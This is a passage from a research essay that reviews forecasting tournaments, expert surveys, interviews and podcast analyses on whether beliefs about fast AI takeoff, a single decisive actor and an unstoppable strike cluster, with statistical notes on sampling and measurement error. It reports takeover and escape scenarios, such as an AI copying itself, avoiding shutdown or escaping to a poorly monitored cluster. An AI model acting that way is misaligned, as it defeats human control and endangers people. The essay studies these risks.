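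None of the outcomes that METR describes is a takeover by one actor. Energy use could double in a world of evenly matched competitors, and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 is far short of world domination. The study's full write-up profiles how each participant updated, but only on an earlier step, which is how their probability of acceleration changes with different advances in AI research ability. The study had only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and METR calls the results suggestive.

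One of the assumptions may soon come true. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. If AI does the same for month-long projects, the study's researchers could ask the same superforecasters again and see whether their median actually rises from 8% to about 18%.

### Extinction if AGI arrives

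The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was larger, but its assumption was less suitable. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks made forecasts, debated them in teams and competed for prizes by explaining their reasoning well in writing. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. "Extinction" included a fall in the population to below 5,000.

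The tournament had no conditional questions about extinction from AI, but the organisers asked some in a survey afterwards. One assumption was that AGI would arrive by 2070. The other was that AI would be "transformative" by then, which the organisers defined as world economic output rising more than 15% above its previous annual record within a year.

| Group | Extinction by 2100 due to AI, no assumption | Extinction by 2100, given AGI | Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI |
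|---|---|---|---|
| 78 superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 1% |
| 21–23 AI experts | 2% | 6% | 3% |

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled and the experts' tripled when they assumed AGI, but a change in wording could account for the superforecasters' whole increase. The later questions were about "the probability of human extinction", without specifying AI as the cause. In the tournament itself, the superforecasters' median for extinction from *any* cause by 2100 had also been 1%.

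AGI by 2070 is an assumption about timelines, and economic growth of 15% is closer to one about speed, but neither amounts to a fast takeoff. The experts' estimate was half as high under the growth assumption as under the AGI assumption, which suggests that they worried more about what AI could do than about how quickly the economy would change. With so few experts, though, a handful of answers could have produced the difference.

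The teams' written arguments address the three beliefs more directly. Some forecasters argued that AI could improve itself to a very high level very quickly, that humans would struggle to stay in control during a fast takeoff, and that they might get only a few attempts at aligning AI. Others expected people to defend themselves, and thought AI might improve security as well as weaken it. One argument for extinction described AI systems fighting one another for resources, with no single winner and with humans dying as a side effect.

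These arguments show that some participants connected speed with loss of control, but not how many, because each team wrote one summary for all its members. The members who expected a fast takeoff may not have been the ones who feared losing control.

### Sceptics and concerned experts compare their reasons

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why superforecasters and AI experts disagreed so much. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31.

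The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why they changed their forecasts.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Of the leading cruxes, this was the closest to a question about control. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the 22.7-point gap between their estimates by 1.2 percentage points, or about 5%.

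Near-term economic effects and advances in many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes, perhaps because both groups already expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

However, the groups disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. This could be a disagreement about takeoff speed, since some sceptics thought that AI would long be unable to do certain tasks or would need strong physical abilities to have drastic effects. It could also be a disagreement about control, if sceptics expect humans to remain in charge of machines much more capable than people. The Forecasting Research Institute says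 more research is needed to explain the sceptics' long interval.

The institute lists four main sources of the long-term disagreement:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant domain
- how often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

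The first of these is close to the belief in a fast takeoff, and the last two are close to the belief in an unstoppable strike. The concerned group was more pessimistic about all of them, so the beliefs do cluster in this sample. But the organisers recruited people because they disagreed about the overall risk, which could produce this pattern even if the beliefs were unconnected in the wider population. Suppose half the people who expect a fast takeoff also expect an unstoppable strike, and so do half the people who don't expect a fast takeoff. A study that recruited only people who hold both beliefs or neither would still find a perfect correlation.

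The groups' general outlooks could also connect the beliefs. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Someone who assumes slow change has a reason to doubt both a fast takeoff and a sudden defeat of humanity, even if they see no causal link between the two.

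The study included no questions about how the cruxes depended on one another. The institute acknowledges that it therefore can't tell how people would react to particular combinations of events, which we would need to know to measure dependence among the three beliefs.

### Which events would change a forecaster's mind

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used a more systematic method to find informative events. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The interviewees named events that would change their estimates, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had already happened. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how each possible answer would change their own probability of extinction.

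"Acceleration" was the largest of four categories, with 36% of the question topics, and harms caused by AI made up 20%. But a topic that experts often raise may not change minds. The table lists the five most informative of the new questions that McCaslin and colleagues compared with popular questions from forecasting websites. A score of 100% would mean that the answer to a question was as informative as learning whether extinction would happen.

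| Event | Average score among superforecasters |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of assets, votes or other freedoms | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning reaches a given level | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, at a cost of over $5 million | 1.59% |
| Pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible | 1.37% |

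One of the popular questions, about AI matching human intelligence, scored only 0.14%. The superforecasters learned more from visible harm and loss of control than from a capability milestone. Experts found questions about advanced capabilities and alignment more useful than the superforecasters did, though McCaslin and colleagues consider this evidence weak.

The score measures how informative an answer about one event is by the average size of the change it causes in a forecast of another. This average also depends on how likely the first event is, so a forecaster with a low score may still see a connection between the two events.

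| Forecaster | Fast takeoff | Extinction | Extinction, given a fast takeoff | Average change | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1% | 50% | 0.1 points | 5% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 28% |

Forecaster A thinks a fast takeoff would make extinction 50 times as likely but almost certainly won't happen, so finding out whether one happens has little value to them. Forecaster B thinks it would make extinction only 1.5 times as likely, yet would learn much more from finding out. Value scores like these are good for choosing which events to watch, but to study clustering we need the conditional probabilities behind them.

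### Slow and rapid progress in the LEAP survey

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked conditional questions on a larger scale. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in the summer of 2025 and will follow AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for three years. Panellists answer many of the questions on the assumption of slow or rapid progress by 2030.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days.

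"Rapid" here means that AI reaches a high level of capability by a fixed date, so the assumption combines timelines with speed. A forecaster could expect the rapid scenario in 2030 followed by a long plateau, or the slow scenario in 2030 followed by a takeoff within months in 2045.

The wave of May and June 2026 was about risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave these probabilities for a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

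| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

This is the best evidence so far that individual experts think faster progress would make a catastrophe more likely, although the ratio of two medians may differ from the typical expert's ratio. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed is dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

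Panellists also expected rapid progress to bring large benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. The median prediction for life expectancy in the United States in 2100 was 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Much of the link between speed and catastrophe in these forecasts may therefore reflect a broader belief that more capable AI would have larger effects, both good and bad.

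Even so, many forecasters think rapid progress would have limited effects. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues predicted that the US economy would grow by only 3.5% a year in the rapid scenario, a rate with precedents in the years after the Second World War. People who expect superhuman AI to have such modest economic effects probably don't expect its owner to take over the world.

Karger and colleagues also tried to separate disagreement about the pace of AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and thinks it would add 1 percentage point to growth, while another gives it a 40% chance and thinks it would add 6 points. Their expected gains are 0.2 and 2.4 points. The second economist's figure would fall to 1.2 with the first one's view of the pace, and to 0.4 with the first one's view of the effects. In the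 real data, too, differences over long-run outcomes came mainly from beliefs about effects. The METR pilot had a similar result for extreme events, though it involved different people and different outcomes.

### Probabilities or guesses about other panellists

To calculate someone's overall risk estimate from these conditional forecasts, we also need to know how likely they think each scenario is. In the first LEAP report, experts gave an average of 23% for rapid progress, but the question asked what percentage of *LEAP panellists* would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI, not how likely each scenario was.

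The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that two forecasters can give the same answer for different reasons. One might think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panellist will recognise it, and a 77% chance that none will see rapid progress. Another might be almost certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Both would answer 23%. If both gave a catastrophe a 10% chance under rapid progress, that scenario would add 2.3 percentage points to the first forecaster's overall risk estimate and almost nothing to the second's.

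titotal also suspected that many respondents had misread the long and complicated question. If so, some answers may be ordinary probabilities after all, mixed with guesses about the panel. titotal recommended asking for the probability of each scenario directly, and adding separate questions that can be scored. As a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noted, the institute corrected both that post and the report. It defended its use of a question that it could score later, and said the problem did not affect the report's main findings.

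The dispute doesn't undermine the 2% and 10% estimates for catastrophe by 2100, because panellists gave those on the assumption that a scenario had happened. Because of the dispute, though, nobody should multiply them by the 23%. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking respondents for their own probabilities of the three scenarios.

### The missing questions about a single leader

The LEAP waves on timelines, risks and benefits ran from April to July 2026. Their published highlights include no question about one actor getting decisively ahead or about humans losing control of AI. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity could come from terrorists, a war or a failure of critical infrastructure, without humans losing control of AI. An earlier wave covered security and geopolitics, where a question about one country's lead would fit best.

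The highlighted question closest to AI takeover is about authoritarian government. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The main argument was that AI improves the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. This outcome would concentrate power within countries, but it would leave at least four authoritarian states among the ten, each able to check the others.

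One extra set of questions would provide much of what is missing. Panellists could estimate the chance that one company, state or AI system will be able to overrule all the others by 2050, once assuming slow progress and once assuming rapid progress. They could then assume that such an actor exists and estimate the chance that the rest of the world could still stop it. Each person's answers would give the conditional probabilities in the original chain.

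LEAP could also measure how people's beliefs correlate across topics, because the same panellists answer questions on many subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the most accurate forecasters of AI progress and see what they believe about other topics (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). There is plenty of disagreement to study, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that differences between experts made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

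### Do the same people's beliefs move together?

A panel can also show whether people who change their minds about how fast AI will progress change their minds about how dangerous it is. LEAP repeated a question for the first time in April and May 2026, nine months after its first wave. Panellists rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

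The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual answers rose by more than one point for 15% of participants and fell by more than one point for 11%. That is enough change to study, but a single repeated question can't show whether two beliefs change together.

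The institute could test each person's consistency by repeating its questions about the scenarios and about catastrophe. Suppose there are only two scenarios, rapid and slow progress, and someone gives a catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance under rapid progress and a 2% chance under slow progress. If they raise their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, their overall estimate of catastrophe should rise from 3.6% to 5.2%. If it stays at 3.6%, they must have either changed their conditional estimates or failed to connect the two beliefs.

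Forecasters have had reason to update their views. In a follow-up to the Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Forecasts for 2025 were better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, but the median forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low.

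The AI Futures Project publishes more frequent updates from a much smaller group. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads quickly to superintelligence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress was running at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The update's forecasts assume that AI development will go as fast as is technically feasible.

Each author also gave weights to three methods of predicting when AI will automate coding. One starts from "coding uplift", a measure of how much AI speeds up programming. Evidence about coding uplift can affect both timelines and takeoff speed, because AI that accelerates its own development brings human-level AI closer and can shorten the time from there to superintelligence. We would need each author's probabilities for a single decisive actor and an unstoppable strike, before and after an update,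 to find out whether those two beliefs change as well.

Even if all three beliefs rose together, the reason might be social. In the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. People who change their minds because their colleagues did may adopt several new beliefs at once, as in Converse's account of ideas that spread in packages. Asking for conditional probabilities at each wave would help to distinguish social influence from reasoning, because someone who only follows the group need not think that one belief makes another more likely.

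## Studies that sort respondents into camps

Some researchers have grouped people's beliefs about AI directly, instead of asking for the probability of each event. None has found a camp that expects a fast takeoff, a single decisive actor and an unstoppable strike, mainly because they asked about other beliefs. Such a camp would be strong evidence that the three beliefs cluster. The data can still help show whether people fall into camps at all or differ only in how worried they are.

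### Two worldviews

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, concluded that AI experts cluster into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings.

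| Statement (shortened) | All | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 3.34 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
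| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

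The averages for safety researchers probably come from only seven people, since all nine averages are multiples of one-seventh. Field found most of these researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, so they may also have read and discussed the same arguments.

None of the nine statements is about takeoff speed, a single decisive actor or an unstoppable strike. The first statement is only about timelines. The statement about turning AIs off is the closest to a strike, but someone who disagrees with it may think only that an AI's owners could lose control of it, and still expect governments to be able to destroy its data centres. Respondents also said how soon humanity *should* build AGI, which is a preference, not a forecast.

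### Linked statements and groups of people

To find the worldviews, Field drew a network of the most strongly correlated statements, linking any two whose correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. People who agreed that AIs will be tools also tended to agree that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off. People who expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation also tended to want researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. Field inferred the two worldviews from these links, and describes no formal method for dividing respondents into groups or testing how many groups there are.

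Some of the links may be weak. With a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The links also connect statements rather than respondents, so the same network could appear if respondents formed no camps and differed only in how concerned they were.

Suppose people differ only in how worried they are about AI. Answers to the two alarming statements each have a correlation of 0.6 with this worry, answers to the three reassuring ones each have a correlation of −0.6, and the five answers are otherwise unrelated. Two statements on the same side then have a correlation of 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6), and two on opposite sides −0.36. If we join only the pairs with a correlation of 0.25 or above, the statements form two separate groups, even though the people lie along one continuous scale.

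Many respondents accepted parts of both worldviews. In the published results, 43% agreed with the "tool" view's statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed with the "agent" view's statement that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both.

We can't tell from the spread of the answers whether there are camps. Ratings of the statement that AIs will be tools had a standard deviation of 1.07. If half the respondents had chosen 2 and the other half 4, the standard deviation would be 1.00. If 40% had chosen 3, with 20% each at 2 and 4 and 10% each at 1 and 5, it would be 1.10. We would need to see how many people chose each rating, and ideally how many gave each combination of ratings.

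Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of which warned about the dangers of AI or other technologies. Their opinions barely changed, and Field takes this as support for the idea that robust worldviews exist. But a text that takes less than five minutes to read may not be very persuasive. The result also can't show how the beliefs depend on one another, because we would have to change one belief to see whether another changes with it.

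Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, did use a formal method, fitting latent class models to the answers of 5,255 American adults in a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024. Six of the nine questions were about specific worries, such as job losses and misuse of personal information. The others covered trust in AI, excitement about it and regulation. The nine questions, like Field's statements, did not mention any of the three beliefs.

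Rafe and colleagues settled on four classes. Three look like increasing levels of concern. The typical member is "somewhat concerned" in one, "very concerned" in the largest of the four and close to the top of the scale in another. The fourth class, about 11% of the public, gave more varied answers and had the most trust in AI.

Rafe and colleagues used several measures to choose the number of classes, including a score that improves with fit to the data and worsens with complexity. This score kept improving with every class they added, up to the seven they tested. They chose four because the improvement slowed after that and a fifth class would have left one group with only 1.5% of the sample. A smooth scale would produce this pattern, since each extra class cuts it into finer steps, but so could real camps if answers were also related within each camp. So even with thousands of respondents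 and nine questions, it is hard to show that a population divides into a definite number of groups.

### What people bring up in interviews

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked directly about an intelligence explosion, which they defined as AI building better AI at an increasing pace until the process no longer needs people. None of their 14 main questions was about a single decisive actor or an unstoppable strike, so those subjects could come up only in a follow-up question or if a participant raised them.

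| What participants said | Number out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is one of the most severe and urgent risks | 20 |
| It would make other AI risks worse | 18 |
| AI would advance faster than people can understand or control it | 17 |
| Technical constraints cast doubt on explosive growth | 16 |
| Whoever automates AI research first could concentrate power | 6 |
| AI systems cannot recursively improve themselves | 2 |

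The first and fourth rows add up to 36, so at least 11 of the 25 participants both ranked automated AI research among the most serious risks and expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, which means the two groups are not opposing camps. Many participants seem to think that explosive growth is uncertain but would be dangerous, or that automated research would be dangerous even without it.

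The fifth row is the closest to belief in a single decisive actor. It covers the concern that a company, country or group with automated research could pull ahead faster than anyone else could catch up. One participant, a former researcher at a leading AI company, feared that the first to succeed would gain permanent control over future AI development.

The other 19 participants did not necessarily reject this idea. They may not have thought of it during the interview, or may have spent their time on risks they considered more urgent. The count would be six if 15 participants held the belief and 40% of them mentioned it, or if only six held it and all of them mentioned it.

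In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which describes interviews with 17 AI safety experts, McLean warns against treating silence as disagreement. Four experts thought a "hard takeoff" likely, meaning one that takes months, days or even hours, and one thought it unlikely. McLean did not count the views of the other 12. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed. The counts don't show how many of the four who expected a hard takeoff were among these seven, so it could be anywhere from none to all four.

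The counts from Field and colleagues have the same limitation, because the published totals are consistent with opposite patterns. Six participants mentioned concentrated power. Separately, 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth and nine did not. If all six were among the nine without doubts, 67% of that group would have mentioned concentrated power, compared with none of the doubters, and the two beliefs would seem closely connected. If all six were doubters, the figures would be 0% and 38%, and the connection would run the other way.

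Participants also discussed how long a leader could stay ahead. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether AI companies would release models that can accelerate AI research, half expected companies to keep the models for internal use. In 12 interviews, participants argued that releasing the models would help competitors. In three interviews, they doubted that companies could preserve their advantage, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries independently. Someone convinced by these doubts could expect a fast takeoff but not a single winner.

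David Krueger, whom McLean interviewed and who later worked on the 2025 interviews, may hold such a combination of beliefs. He found it highly plausible that the world could go from only moderate disruption to "superhuman AI systems running amok" in less than a month. Possible causes included recursive self-improvement and tension between countries that leads them to abandon safeguards. McLean describes a very fast change and a loss of control, but with several AI systems and no clear winner.

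### Differences between employers

Field and colleagues found that people's expectations about automating AI research often varied with where they worked. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to it. Academics more often expected major obstacles, although one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Former employees of the AI companies had mixed views.

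The participants offered several explanations. Those at the companies said that colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement and that managers encouraged it. They also thought they took the idea more seriously because they had watched progress from the inside. One PhD student said that people who raise such ideas in universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants pointed out that strong believers leave academia to join the companies, and sceptics added that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. If beliefs about AI spread through workplaces in these ways, they could cluster like Converse's "packages".

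The method may have exaggerated the split. Severin Field developed the themes alone, so nobody could measure how often a second reader would have agreed. For the charts that compare employers, the team had Anthropic's model Claude classify each transcript. Their published example prompt includes the participant's type of employer, so Claude could have classified an ambiguous participant as a sceptic because that person was an academic. The team could check for this by having a person classify the same transcripts without seeing the employer.

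In the 2025 survey, academics and people in industry gave much more similar answers. Their average ratings differed by less than half a point on all nine statements, and people in industry were slightly more likely to call the risks overstated. The larger gap was between safety researchers and everyone else. On whether the risks are overstated, for example, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because "industry" in the survey included ordinary engineers as well as researchers at leading AI companies.

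Field also found that respondents who were more familiar with safety research tended to be more concerned about AI. Among respondents fairly familiar with the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), only 15% agreed that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and those who do may adopt several of its ideas together.

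Answers also differ by employer among people who study AI risk. In May 2021, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% overall, 26% among respondents from OpenAI and 70% among the five from the institute. The other question asked about the same loss from too little technical safety research.

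These answers show how much risk people at each organisation expected, but not what they thought would cause it. Combining answers from organisations with such different averages can also create correlations that don't exist within any single organisation.

### Arguments from podcasts

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the reasons people give for their views. They used almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Their method has four main steps:

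1. Language models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. Two models separately list the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model combines their work. The models label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also add premises that the guest never stated but that the argument needs.
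3. The models label each conclusion as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. The researchers then pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different guest.
4. If the two conclusions contradict each other, the models look for the premises that conflict. A conflict is a "root" disagreement if it doesn't depend on another one.

This produced 9,182 pairs on existential risk, and the models classified 7,526 of them as containing contradictory conclusions. The table compares the types of premise guests used with the types of root disagreement between them.

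| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were therefore about what will happen or what causes what. Disagreements about Bostrom's scenario would mostly fall into these two categories, because belief in a fast takeoff is a forecast and the idea that it would produce a single winner is a causal claim. However, the categories also include many other disputes, such as whether AI will develop its own goals.

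The result can't show that the guests form two camps, because Koçak and colleagues divided the conclusions into optimistic and pessimistic ones before comparing them. They had to exclude 40 pairs about existential risk because the same guest had reached both the optimistic and the pessimistic conclusion, sometimes in different episodes.

The individual arguments are more useful for studying the three beliefs. The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejected all three in one interview. He expected superintelligence to emerge gradually, through systems that are each a little smarter than the last. He thought breakthroughs would spread quickly through the technology industry, preventing any single actor from gaining a lasting decisive advantage. He also argued that if some AI systems went rogue, people could use the good ones against them.

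We can't tell from this whether LeCun rejects one belief *because* he rejects another. Koçak and colleagues represent his case as three parallel arguments that the risks are manageable, and gradual progress and the rapid spread of breakthroughs belong to different arguments. So he could change his mind about takeoff speed and still think that breakthroughs spread quickly. But whether they would spread quickly *enough* does depend on takeoff speed because, as Bostrom argued, even a small lead can be decisive if the takeoff is short enough.

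The pessimists' arguments differ. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, described an AI that escapes to a poorly monitored computing cluster and improves itself until it is smart enough to kill everyone. This scenario involves a single AI and an unstoppable strike, but the premises extracted from his argument include no timescale for the improvement. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee control of a self-modifying system forever, and that a catastrophic failure would leave no second chance. His argument doesn't require a fast takeoff or a single winner.

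The comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy also raises a doubt about the fourth step. The models classified LeCun's forecast of gradual progress as incompatible with Yampolskiy's forecast that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves. Both forecasts could be true, since a system could modify itself gradually. Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but this check did not cover the models' classifications of which premises conflict.

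Koçak and colleagues also count the guests who told each causal story about existential risk. Ten said that self-improving AI would escape human control, 12 that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity or cause it catastrophic harm, and seven that concentrated control of AI would enable authoritarian rule. The counts don't show how many of the ten also told either of the other two stories.

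A researcher could use the corpus to test whether the three beliefs cluster, by recording whether each guest accepted, rejected or did not mention each belief and then counting the combinations. The team has made its analysis data available, which would save much of the work. As with the interviews, many guests would have said nothing about at least one belief, partly because the host chooses most of the questions.

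Any test of clustering should also count only the premises that guests stated themselves. The models added other premises on the assumption that each guest's argument is coherent, and about three-quarters of the conclusions rely on at least one of these. Suppose a guest says that the first company to build superintelligence will rule the world. To complete the argument, a model might add that nobody else will be able to stop the company. If the researcher counted this as the guest's own belief, the data would show a connection between the second and third beliefs only because the model had added one of them.

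## How sampling and measurement error distort a correlation

In any of these datasets, the measured correlation between expecting a fast takeoff and expecting a single decisive actor could be far from the true one. Chance, careless answers, the choice of respondents and the wording of the questions all affect it, and they don't all push it in the same direction.

### Small samples

A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved a result. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true figure. The table gives the interval around an observed correlation of 0.4 for the sample sizes in earlier sections.

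| People | Sample of this size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Reviewers of Carlsmith's report | −0.23 to 0.79 |
| 21 | Superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises in 2022 | −0.04 to 0.71 |
| 75 | Safety and governance researchers in the 2020 survey | 0.19 to 0.57 |
| 285 | Typical number of answers to one takeoff question in 2023 | 0.30 to 0.49 |

To calculate these, we first convert the correlation $r$ to a scale on which chance errors roughly follow a bell curve:

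$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\dfrac{1+r}{1-r}$, with a standard error of $\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$

For 12 people, $z$ is 0.42 and its standard error is 1/3. The 95% interval for $z$ is 0.42 ± 1.96/3, or −0.23 to 1.08, which converts back to a correlation between −0.23 and 0.79.

Sampling error can make a correlation too high or too low, but selective reporting tends to exaggerate it. With 12 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the true correlation is 0.3 and researchers report only those that pass, every positive correlation they report will be nearly twice the true value or more.

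### Unreliable answers

People who answer the same question twice often give different numbers, even if they haven't changed their minds. A question's reliability is the share of the variation in its answers that comes from real differences between people instead of this kind of noise. If the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the other, it pulls the correlation towards zero:

$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$

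A true correlation of 0.7 between questions with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 would therefore appear as 0.7 × √0.3, or about 0.38.

Anyone who knows the reliabilities can correct a correlation for measurement error, but the correction also magnifies sampling error. With 75 people, an observed correlation of 0.38 has an interval of about 0.17 to 0.56. After correction, the interval runs from 0.31 to slightly above 1, the maximum possible correlation.

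Some survey answers about AI are clearly careless. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people, most of whom had worked for the US government. For each milestone in AI progress, respondents gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. These years have to come in that order, but 17 people mixed them up and another two exactly reversed them.

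The best way to measure reliability is to ask the same people twice, which few AI surveys have done. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey and matched 49 people's answers across the two years (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The group's aggregate forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. That shift alone is little evidence about reliability, which depends on how far individuals moved relative to one another.

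The LEAP panel's repeated question about AI's impact is more helpful. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of the matched participants stayed within one point of their original answer after nine months. If the changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 points. The question's reliability is then about 0.6 if the standard deviation of answers across panellists is 1 point, and about 0.9 if it is 2 points. People may have good reasons to change their minds in nine months, so a repeat after a few weeks would be a better test.

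Crude answer options weaken a correlation, much as noise does. Suppose two sets of answers follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. If a researcher splits each set at its median into "yes" and "no", the correlation between the yes/no answers (phi) is only 0.33.

### Who ends up in the sample

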